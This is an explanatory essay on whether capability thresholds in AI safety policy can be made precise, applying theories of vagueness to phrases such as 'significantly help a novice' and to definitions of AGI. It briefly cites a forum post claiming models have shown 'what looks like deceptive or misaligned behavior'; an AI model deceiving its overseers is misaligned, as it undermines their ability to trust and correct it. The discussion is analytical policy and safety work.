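# Can capability thresholds in AI policy be made precise, or are they inherently vague?

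## What capability thresholds are for, and the different ways a line can be unclear

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a policy requires some action or a forecast counts as fulfilled. AI companies use these thresholds to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to publish them, and forecasters need them to specify what they are predicting. Some thresholds are numbers, but many are phrases in ordinary English, such as "significantly help a novice build a weapon", which critics often call vague. They may mean that the phrase has no sharp boundary, that it has two meanings, that no test can check whether a model meets it, or that it sets the threshold at the wrong level. Each problem has a different remedy, and philosophers who study words like "tall" and "heap" have worked out how to tell most of these problems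 apart.

### If-then commitments and forecasts

Capability thresholds in policy usually take the form of if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general pattern. Once a model has some dangerous capability X, called the "tripwire", its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are ready.

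The worked example there concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the tripwire if it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Its developer may then deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model and undo its training to refuse. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not even store the model.

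The notes to the example define some of its terms. The malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance is, for instance, anything above 10 percent. The notes do not define "catastrophically damaging" and give only the toll of past pandemics for comparison, including 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19.

Capability thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects a model to reach the threshold next year expects safeguards soon, while someone who thinks no model ever will expects little more than some testing. The commitment works only if both will recognize when a model has reached the threshold.

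Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the "then" half of its policy by dropping its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists capability thresholds and mitigations in a table, but as recommendations for the whole industry. On its own, the company commits to a more modest set.

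Forecasts also use capability thresholds, but crossing one settles a prediction instead of triggering an action. The forecaster attaches a date or a probability to a named milestone, such as a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (a system that roughly matches human abilities across the board) by 2035, and somebody later has to judge whether the milestone arrived. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines the two uses. It lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, among them an AI that shows "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior", and concludes that models have now "done or nearly-done" all of them. That conclusion depends heavily on how we read "looks like" and "nearly", and a commitment to pause when a model meets a condition does not require a pause when a model nearly meets it.

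### What a threshold can measure

A compute threshold is based on how much arithmetic goes into training a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

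A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In a well-known example from American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches an AI version, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points.

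Other thresholds are defined by an effect on the world. Forecasters, for example, use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term suits forecasts better than safety policies, because a safety policy has to take effect before a catastrophe happens. The outcome-based thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum describes avoid this problem by starting from a list of intolerable outcomes and asking whether a model could uniquely enable one of them, which is again a question about capability.

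Quantities that are easier to measure tend to be less directly related to harm. Developers can count compute, and even predict it, early in a model's development. But better algorithms now get more ability out of less compute, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. People care about the risk itself, but AI has no equivalent of aviation's accident records, and Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates highly unreliable. They recommend deciding first how much risk is acceptable, using that to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

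Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. The Carnegie Endowment's example shows how much those factors can matter. Tight enough controls on key materials and DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice, so the same model could be dangerous in one country and much less so in another.

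### "Tall", and the sorites argument

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply and no further fact about the case seems to settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him to the nearest millimetre does not settle whether he is tall, and neither does thinking harder about the word.

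Adding a middle category does not help much either. If everyone agrees to call such men "tallish", there are two lines to find, one between tall and tallish and one between tallish and not tall, and neither is clearer than the original line. A company that grades its models low, medium, high and critical has the same problem at three boundaries.

Borderline cases give rise to an old puzzle, the sorites argument, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap", since the original concerned grains of wheat. For "tall" it runs:

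1. A man 2.10 metres in height is tall.
2. If a man of some height is tall, then a man one millimetre shorter is also tall.
3. So a man of 2.099 metres is tall.
4. So a man of 2.098 metres is tall, and so on down, a millimetre at a time.
5. So, after 900 steps, a man of 1.20 metres is tall.

The conclusion is absurd, and the argument works just as well upwards, from the short man to the result that nobody is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists what such an argument needs: an ordering of values along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first value and false of the last. The argument depends on its second premise, which philosophers call tolerance. Graff (1997) warns in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* that rejecting this premise, though the obvious reply, does not by itself solve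 the puzzle. If tolerance fails, some tall man on the list has a neighbour a millimetre shorter who is not tall, and no one can say where that happens. Theories of vagueness disagree mainly about whether that line exists but is hidden, or does not exist at all.

"Significantly help a novice" is unclear in the same way. A trial could measure how many more novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with a model than without it. A rise of 50 percentage points would clearly be significant help, and reducing it by a tenth of a point could hardly make the help insignificant. But after 500 such reductions, the rise is zero and the model doesn't help at all.

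AI developers can take those steps with real models. Many assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues note that some use their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline. Each release then passes because it adds only a little risk to the one before, and the total can climb undetected. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same worry about gradually normalizing risk. Fixing the baseline, for instance at the tools people had in 2021, stops the drift but does not show where on the fixed scale the line belongs.

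Someone has to choose where to draw an exact line for a vague word. An amusement park that admits riders from 140 centimetres has picked a cut-off for its own purpose rather than discovered where tallness begins. Philosophers call such a cut-off a precisification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises judging the choice by its simplicity, fit with existing usage and fruitfulness, rather than by whether it is true. A two-metre minimum would be just as exact but useless to the park. The vagueness of a word therefore never prevents a policy from drawing an exact line, and the difficulty is in drawing one that serves the policy's purpose.

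### Troubles that only look like vagueness

A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, and choosing one removes the ambiguity. Someone who calls a man tall may mean tall for a jockey or tall for a basketball player, and can clear this up by saying which, though some jockeys will still be borderline cases. In early 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean two things. AI might double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, or it might double the productivity of researchers, who could still have to wait for chips. Anthropic (2026) chose the first reading in a revision that April, which removed the ambiguity but left open how to measure a doubling of progress.

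A case can also be unclear because of ignorance. A man seen from across a field may look borderline tall, but measuring him could show that he is two metres tall. Much of the uncertainty about AI models is of this sort. A model that fails a test might pass with better prompts, more tools or further training, and a model that passes may have memorized similar problems. The Carnegie Endowment describes an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise get the model, basic equipment, and some time and money, try to make the weapon, and are compared with a control group. Nobody should run this experiment, but imagining its results helps to tell ignorance from vagueness. A question is unclear through ignorance if the full results would answer it, and through vagueness if people could have every result and still disagree, for example over whether a 12-point improvement is "significant".

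Real cases mix both kinds of unclarity. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for a model that could "fully automate" the job of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A long trial of the model in the actual job would have removed some of that doubt, but it would not have shown how much supervision "fully" allows. Still, it is a mistake to give up on precision too early, because some boundaries that seem vague can be located. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends.

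Sometimes a threshold is unclear because it leaves out too much detail. "Over one metre in height" is a sharp description of a man but nearly useless, and "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers with no borderline cases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds a gap of this kind in company policies, which often fail to specify whether a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets does so when used by a novice or by an expert. The drafter can fix this by adding the missing detail.

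Better wording can't settle disagreement about what ought to count. Suppose a police force requires recruits to be 1.70 metres tall. Everyone can agree on each recruit's height and still disagree about whether the minimum should be lower, or whether height has anything to do with police work. Most AI thresholds rest on the idea of an acceptable level of risk, and the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) concedes in a footnote that there is no consensus on what that level is. Koessler and colleagues say the open questions are how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to answer. Exact wording may even make this kind of dispute worse, since a loose phrase can let two sides sign a text they understand differently.

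Lawyers have long dealt with this mixture. *Vagueness in law and language* (Waldron, 1994) gives a philosophical account of the various problems of meaning that they group under "void for vagueness", the doctrine that lets American courts strike down a law too unclear to follow. Anesa, using examples from a European directive on environmental assessment, holds that laws are bound to contain some vague wording and that this does not endanger the rule of law, though people may exploit vagueness to shape a text.

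### The six parts of a threshold

An amusement park's height limit has more parts than the number on the sign. The ride operator has to make sure the safety bar will hold the rider, and checks height because it is easy to measure. An AI capability threshold has the same parts, shown here for the Carnegie Endowment's weapons tripwire.

| Part | Height rule at a ride | Weapons-advice tripwire |
|---|---|---|
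| Concept | Big enough for the safety bar to hold | Able to stand in for an expert adviser on weapons |
| Stand-in measure | Height | Novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones |
| Scale | Centimetres | Percentage who succeed, against a control group without the model |
| Cut-off | 140 | The success rate that matches a 10 percent chance with a real weapon |
| Evidence rule | One reading, shoes off; in doubt, no ride | Act when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof |
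| Decider | The attendant | The company, its board, an outside auditor or a regulator |

A threshold can be exact in one part and unclear in another. The compute line in the AI Act has a clear scale and an exact cut-off, but the measure is only loosely connected to the danger. Anthropic's "two years into one" threshold had nearly the opposite problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls an earlier version of it quite precise in quantitative terms, but objects that Anthropic did not indicate how it would measure the acceleration.

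The evidence rule matters more than its place near the bottom of the table suggests. Most tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Someone has to decide in advance how to treat a model that passes, and it matters who decides, because a company may have a reason to resolve the doubt in its own favour. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report the company's own reasoning that this gave it an incentive not to declare the threshold reached.

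## Whether a vague term has a hidden sharp boundary

The phrase "significantly help a novice" is close to the wording of real policies and can illustrate how the main theories of vagueness differ. Suppose that in a company's laboratory trial, 5 percent of novices succeed without a model and 60 percent succeed with a very capable one. Everyone agrees that a model does not significantly help if it leaves the rate at 5 percent, and that it does if it raises the rate to 60 percent.

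The sorites argument can use 56 imaginary models, one for each whole-number success rate from 5% to 60%. It starts with the 60% model and, after 55 steps of one percentage point each, reaches the 5% model, which changes nothing.

Nearly all philosophers reject the tolerance premise, which here is the claim that a single point never makes the difference. They disagree about what follows from rejecting it, and each theory has different implications for someone drafting the rule. These differences may matter less in practice than in philosophy. Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that the choice of theory has less far-reaching consequences for law than people often think.

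### A line nobody can find

Epistemicists, among them Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, accept that somewhere in the series there is a last model that significantly helps, and that the model one point below it does not. They take vagueness to be our ignorance of where that boundary lies. On this view, "The 25% model significantly helps" is either true or false, and ordinary logic applies without changes.

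They still have to explain why nobody could find the line, even with perfectly accurate trial results. Williamson's explanation is that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who guesses the size of a stadium crowd and happens to get it exactly right does not know the number, because they could so easily have been wrong. Suppose that the line in fact falls at 24 percent, so that the 24% model significantly helps and the 23% model does not. The argument then runs:

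1. Anyone who had found the line would know that the 24% model significantly helps.
2. A person knows that a model significantly helps only if they are in no danger of error about models almost exactly like it. So the model one point below must significantly help too.
3. If anyone knew that the 24% model significantly helps, then, the 23% model would significantly help.
4. It does not.
5. So nobody knows that the 24% model significantly helps, and nobody has found the line.

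The same reasoning applies wherever the line falls. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, argues that the risk of error comes from language, so it remains even if the laboratory's success rate is exact. What a word means depends on how people use it. If people had used "significant help" slightly more strictly, the line would have been at 25 percent without any speaker noticing, and they would have wrongly gone on calling the 24 percent model a significant help.

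Most philosophers find it incredible that loose everyday talk could fix a line at 24 percent rather than 25. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, remarked that the idea would seem hardly better than a superstition if Williamson and Sorensen had not begun to explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemicists reply that critics overestimate the role of decisions in meaning, because words acquire much of their meaning by default. Williamson holds that a statement is false if nothing makes it true, so there would be a line even if usage were evenly split.

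They also have an argument from betting. For each of the 55 steps, someone could bet that significant help does not stop there. Each bet looks safe, but anyone who takes all 55 must lose one, because the series begins with significant help and ends without it. If the lowest rate that counts as significant is equally likely to be any whole number from 15 to 35, each of the 21 bets in that range has about a 95 percent chance of winning. On this account, the tolerance premise seems true because people round 95 percent up to certainty, which is harmless for a single step but leads to absurdity when repeated at every step.

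Mahtani (2008) objects to the margin-for-error argument in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, presenting cases of inexact knowledge to which it does not apply. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, describe beliefs that fail Williamson's test of safety but are still knowledge. They add that even if knowledge did require passing the test, this would not show that the cut-offs are unknowable. Philosophers who believe in a hidden boundary also disagree about why we cannot know where it is. Sorensen's explanation is that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true, which Williamson rejects in *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007).

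Epistemicists hold that a vague term has a sharp boundary we cannot know. On this view, a correct threshold exists, but a drafter cannot check whether the rule matches it, so it makes sense to leave a margin. If missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a safe one, the rule should trigger at a success rate of about 15 percent, the lowest plausible boundary. The rule also needs a margin for measurement error. In a trial with 100 novices, a measured success rate of 25 percent is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, though a larger trial would narrow that range.

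### True wherever the line goes

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a lack of meaning rather than of knowledge. On this view, speakers have never settled exactly how much help is significant, so there is no hidden boundary to discover. But they have settled enough to rule out some ways of making the phrase exact, and the remaining ways are called its admissible precisifications. Under Fine's theory, known as supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

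Suppose that the admissible cut-offs are the 21 whole numbers from 15 to 35, where the cut-off is the lowest success rate that counts.

| Statement | Cut-offs on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 12% model significantly helps | 0 of 21 | False |
| The 40% model significantly helps | 21 of 21 | True |
| The 25% model significantly helps | 11 of 21 | Neither |
| The 25% model significantly helps or it does not | 21 of 21 | True |
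| The 25% model significantly helps and the 28% model does not | 0 of 21 | False |
| The cut-off is 24 percent | 1 of 21 | Neither |
| There is a cut-off | 21 of 21 | True |

"There is a cut-off" is true because every precisification has one. But each precisification puts the cut-off in a different place, so no statement that names a particular cut-off is true. The tolerance premise is false on all 21 precisifications, so the sorites argument fails without anyone having to say where the cut-off is.

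The row comparing the 25% and 28% models shows Fine's main reason for the theory. Both halves of that statement are borderline, yet the whole is plainly false, since the second model meets any standard that the first meets. Fine calls such links penumbral connections. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red, which is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and small" is unsettled. A theory based only on the status of each half would have to give both statements the same status.

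Critics suspect double talk in saying that there is a cut-off and then saying that there isn't really one. Graff (2000) makes this complaint precise in *Shifting Sands*. Fine designed the theory to respect our intuitions about pairs like the 25% and 28% models, but he gives no weight to our equally firm intuition that if there is a cut-off, the question "which one?" has a correct answer.

Fine answers by comparing vague words to ambiguous ones. "John went to the bank" can mean a river bank or a money bank. If John has gone fishing, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings, though neither half is true on both. Fine concedes that the same result is counter-intuitive for vague words, but thinks that giving up "either it significantly helps or it doesn't" would be worse, because we would also have to give up other obvious principles of logic.

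Fine has since changed position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine's 2020 account denies that any single case is borderline in itself. A judge working down from the 60% model must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular model at which the judge must do so. "It significantly helps or it doesn't" still can't be denied for any single model, but Fine rejects the claim that it holds for all 56 together, because that would bring back the sharp cut-off.

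The 1975 theory gives a drafter good reason to stipulate a cut-off. If the meaning of the phrase leaves 21 possible cut-offs open, a drafter who picks 25% contradicts no fact about meaning and can choose based on cost and caution. Penumbral connections do limit the choice. If the policy also has a tier for "moderate" help, the drafter must sharpen both words together so that one tier ends exactly where the other begins. Some conclusions need no stipulated cut-off, and nobody has to settle one before acting on the 40% model.

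### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true, and they measure truth on a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose that "the model significantly helps" has the value 0 for models up to 15% and 1 for models from 35%, and that the value rises by 0.05 with each percentage point in between. The statement is then 0.5 true of the 25% model and 0.65 true of the 28% model.

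The steps of a sorites argument are "if" statements, so the theory needs a rule for their values. The most common one, due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, appears in Shapiro's *primer on vagueness* (2005). With V(P) for the truth value of a statement P, it runs:

- V(if P then Q) = 1, when V(P) ≤ V(Q)
- V(if P then Q) = 1 − (V(P) − V(Q)), when V(P) > V(Q)

An "if" statement falls short of complete truth by the amount of truth lost between its first part and its second. In "if the 26% model significantly helps, so does the 25% model", the first part is 0.55 true and the second is 0.50 true. The loss is 0.05, so the whole statement is 0.95 true.

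The first 25 steps down from 60 percent are completely true, because both models in each pair clearly help. The 20 steps between 35 and 15 percent are each 0.95 true. The last ten are completely true because neither model in each pair provides any significant help. Each step seems acceptable because none falls below 0.95, but twenty losses of 0.05 add up to 1, the full distance from complete truth to complete falsehood. Shapiro reports that the philosopher Dorothy Edgington generalized this into a rule that the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of complete truth by no more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Reasoning from a few nearly true premises is therefore safe, but their shortfalls can add up to a false conclusion over a long chain.

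Penumbral connections, the logical relations between borderline claims, are a problem for this view. On the standard rules, "not P" has the value 1 − V(P), and "P and Q" has the lower of its two parts' values. "The 25% model significantly helps and the 28% model does not" is then 0.35 true, when it ought to be simply false. Edgington responds by dropping the assumption that a compound statement's value depends only on the values of its parts, and Shapiro finds the arguments for doing so convincing.

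*Against metaphysics by fiat* (Zeller, 2025) describes another way for supervaluationists to obtain degrees of truth, which is to calculate the share of admissible precisifications on which a statement is true. This share is 11 out of 21, or about 0.52, for the 25% model, and zero for the troublesome statement about the pair.

The numbers also look too exact. Nobody can say why the 25% model should score 0.50 rather than 0.48, and a theory meant to avoid one unbelievable line now draws many, including the line where complete truth begins. As the philosopher Mark Sainsbury put it, "You do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers degree theorists the reply that iteration can improve a bad model. A single straight line is a bad model of a circle and a triangle is not much better, but a polygon with enough sides is a good one, even though a circle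 has no sides.

A policy can scale its response without taking a position on whether truth comes in degrees. A company might begin extra monitoring at 15 percent and increase it by a twentieth of the full amount with each further point, reaching full strength at 35. Misjudging a model by one point would then change the monitoring by a twentieth of the full amount, whereas with a single cut-off it could make the difference between full monitoring and none. The method suits safeguards that can be increased gradually, such as monitoring or limits on access. It is little use for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because that is a yes-or-no choice.

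### A line that moves when someone looks for it

Contextualists hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary on any given occasion, but that the boundary moves with the comparison people are making. The version by Delia Graff Fara, who earlier published as Delia Graff, fits the example unusually well because it explains other vague adjectives in terms of "significantly". On her analysis, to be tall is to have significantly more height than is typical. Whether a difference is significant depends on someone's interests as well as on its size, so each use of the word raises the question of whose interests count.

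According to Graff, two things can differ and still be the same for present purposes when telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth. Someone making coffee, for example, does not stop to replace a few grains spilled from the scoop. Similarly, for most purposes nobody would bother to treat the 24% and 25% models differently, so the boundary cannot fall between them while people are comparing them. It falls between some other pair that nobody is considering. In Graff's words, the boundary "can never be where we are looking", so searching for it always fails. The tolerance premise is tempting because each instance of it is true when someone checks it.

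Graff also shows that the temptation can disappear when the purpose is exact. For example, if someone wants enough coffee grounds to outweigh a stack of coins on a finely calibrated balance, nobody will insist that one grain can never make a difference.

Diana Raffman, another contextualist, tested the idea in an experiment with two psychologists. Raffman predicted that people naming the colours in a series from blue to green would switch to "green" at some point and, on the way back, keep calling some patches "green" that they had earlier called "blue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experiment confirmed this. Similarly, an evaluator watching success rates rise might start to speak of significant help at 30 percent, and continue to do so down to 22 percent if the rates fell again. In Shapiro's version, which gives conversation a larger role, a borderline case counts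 as significant help if the people discussing it agree to treat it that way.

Jason Stanley raised the best-known objection. Suppose someone argues, "If the first model significantly helps, then the second does too, and if the second does, then the third does too", and so on to the end. Here "does too" keeps the original meaning of "significantly helps" throughout, so the meaning cannot shift, yet the argument is just as tempting.

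Graff can answer that the phrase keeps one meaning throughout, and that the list of models that qualify changes only because people's interests do. But Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticizes that version too. Raffman (2005), in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*, defends contextualism against the criticism, so the dispute remains open.

Graff raises a further difficulty for the theory. A sorites series seems to put every pair in view at once, which would leave no pair for the boundary to fall between. The reply is that nobody can attend to all the pairs together. And if people have any use for the distinction, it is worth drawing somewhere, even though drawing it at any particular place doesn't seem worthwhile.

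Drafters can remedy this by specifying the context in the text: what the help is compared with, which harm it is significant for, and who judges. The theory also gives a reason to worry about marginal-risk assessments, in which companies compare each model with the one before. A committee that only makes such comparisons will keep finding the two models the same for present purposes. Its members would apply a steadier standard if they judged every new model against the same two reference cases, such as one model at 10 percent and another at 40.

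### The borderline of the borderline

The limits of 15 and 35 percent were invented, and no survey of English speakers would produce limits this neat. It is unclear whether 14 percent would also be an admissible cut-off. If nothing settles that, the 14 percent model is a borderline case of a borderline case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

Higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about where the clear cases end, causes trouble for all the theories that sort cases into clear and unclear. Supervaluationists define truth through admissible precisifications, the acceptable ways of making a term precise. But "admissible" is itself vague, and Shapiro notes general agreement that the theory pushes the problem up a level. Fine accepts this consequence and describes sets of admissible precisifications, then sets of those sets, and so on. Degree theorists have to find the point where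 complete truth gives way to almost complete truth.

For epistemicists, the margin for error applies again to knowing that one knows. Suppose the line is at 24 percent and knowledge needs a margin of three points. People can then know that a model significantly helps only from 27 percent upwards, and can know that they know it only from 30. The start of the clear cases is as hard to find as the line itself. Williamson designed a formal treatment of "definitely" that supervaluationists can also use. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* explains that "definitely" works in this treatment much as "necessarily" does in the logic of possibility, so a statement is definitely true if it is true at every point within reach of the actual one.

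Some philosophers doubt that borderline cases have endless levels. Raffman observes that people do not talk about borderline borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of endless levels reply that people also avoid repeating "know" or "million", even though such repetitions are meaningful, if confusing.

A policy that refers borderline models to a review panel therefore needs a rule for which models are borderline. Mistakes in that rule matter less, since a mistake about the 14% model means an unnecessary review or a missed one, and a model that narrowly misses review is far from the clear cases of danger. An endless series of levels also doesn't prevent anyone from drawing an exact line. Fine points out that "small", applied to numbers, may be vague at every level and can still be made perfectly precise.

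### What a stipulated cut-off settles

A company could end the argument by defining "significantly helps a novice" in its policy to mean that at least 25 percent of novices succeed with the model in the trial. The 25% model would then qualify and the 24% model would not, so the tolerance premise would be false by definition. Identifying where it fails would not require a theory of vagueness.

The sentence gives a precise meaning to a new term that is spelled like the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because the word has no such meaning in ordinary English. Listeners will accept the definition as a special use for a special purpose and won't ask why the cutoff is exactly eighteen. But if they miss the definition, they may mistake the result for a fact about children. A company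 that announced "our model does not significantly help novices" based on a 24 percent success rate would invite the same mistake.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that stipulation can do more. She holds that an arbitrary decision, even a coin toss, can settle whether Herbert, a borderline bald man, is bald. Zeller disagrees. We could invent an exact word, "schmald", and establish that Herbert is schmald, but the question of whether he is bald would still be open. After the toss, he still resembles both men who are clearly bald and men who clearly are not. The 24% model is a similar case. There is reason to call its help significant, since nearly one novice in five succeeds with it who would otherwise have failed, but also reason not to, since three-quarters of novices still fail.

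Declarations do settle some questions. In Zeller's example, the person in charge of a new ball game declares that a ball landing on the line is a goal, and from then on it is one, because the rules determine what counts as a goal. A company has the same authority over what its policy requires. It can decide that the 24% model needs no extra safeguards, but that decision doesn't settle whether the model significantly helps novices. A critic can agree that the company applied its rule correctly and still say that the model gives significant help and that the cut-off should be lower. The legal philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson similarly argues that a judge has no special insight into whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but may be well placed to say whether the law should count it as drunk driving.

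Drafters can partly check how well the new term matches the old one. A cut-off of 25 percent leaves every clear case where it was. A cut-off of 50 percent would officially classify models from 35 to 49 percent as not giving significant help, although all of them are clear cases of it. A cut-off of 10 percent departs from ordinary usage in the other direction. A cautious drafter might want that, since a better rule can justify moving some clear cases, but a different name for the category, such as "reportable help", would then be less misleading.

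Even a carefully defined term may turn out to be less exact than it looked. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an example from physics. Newton in effect discovered that it had been unsettled whether "heavier than" meant having more mass or having more weight, and Einstein then discovered that the meaning of "more massive than" was unsettled too. Similarly, a threshold might require that "at least 25 percent of novices succeed," but two laboratories could report different rates for the same model if one counted only first attempts and the other counted any success within a month. The company would then have to choose between the two rates, and the original cut-off would give it no basis for choosing.

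## Artificial general intelligence: a concept with many dimensions and no agreed weights

People often can't agree on which of two AI systems is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One system may know more while the other learns faster, and the meaning of "general intelligence" doesn't determine how much knowledge makes up for slow learning. With tallness, by contrast, people may disagree about where it begins, but they can still rank men by height.

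A drafter can make "tall" exact by choosing one number, the minimum height. Before choosing a cut-off for AGI, the drafter has to choose a list of abilities, a test for each, a group of humans for comparison and a rule for combining the results.

### What the term combines

Most accounts of AGI involve breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, and level, how well it does them. A system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares most about breadth and thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Anyone who cares more about level will think that date is far too early.

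Autonomy is another dimension. Some definitions require a system to act on its own, while others only require it to perform well when prompted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions and finds that those based on human ability tests omit autonomous action without specifying whether answering prompts is enough.

How a system learns matters too. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet. On this view, a model could match human experts at every task on a list and still fall short because it needed too much data to learn them.

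Whether a model counts as AGI can depend on how reliably it has to succeed. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. If a definition requires a system to do a day's work unaided, Astra would meet it at the lower success rate but not at the higher one, and hardly any definition mentions a success rate.

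### What the main definitions measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of several rival definitions that the policy researcher Helen Toner listed in a 2026 essay. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages, and a system might meet the definition by one of these measures but not another. The value of work also changes when machines take it over. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the work humans still do better becomes a larger share.

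*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind framework, classes a system as narrow or general and separately grades its performance against people. A "competent" general system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone (cut-offs as listed in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*).

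These percentiles are exact, but "most tasks" depends on how the tasks are divided. If the list splits programming into twenty tasks and counts nursing as one, a system that is good at programming meets the threshold more easily. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework makes generality all-or-nothing, and they propose five degrees of it instead. Later papers disagree about how the framework rated the models of its time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report a rating of "Emerging AGI", the grade below competent, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the rating as competent but narrow.

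François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles, rejects scores on familiar tasks as a measure of intelligence because he argues that they measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills outside its training data. This definition avoids the problem of weights by using a single dimension, but that dimension is still difficult to measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software for connecting models to the test and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) attributes the difference to OpenAI's version preserving the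 model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

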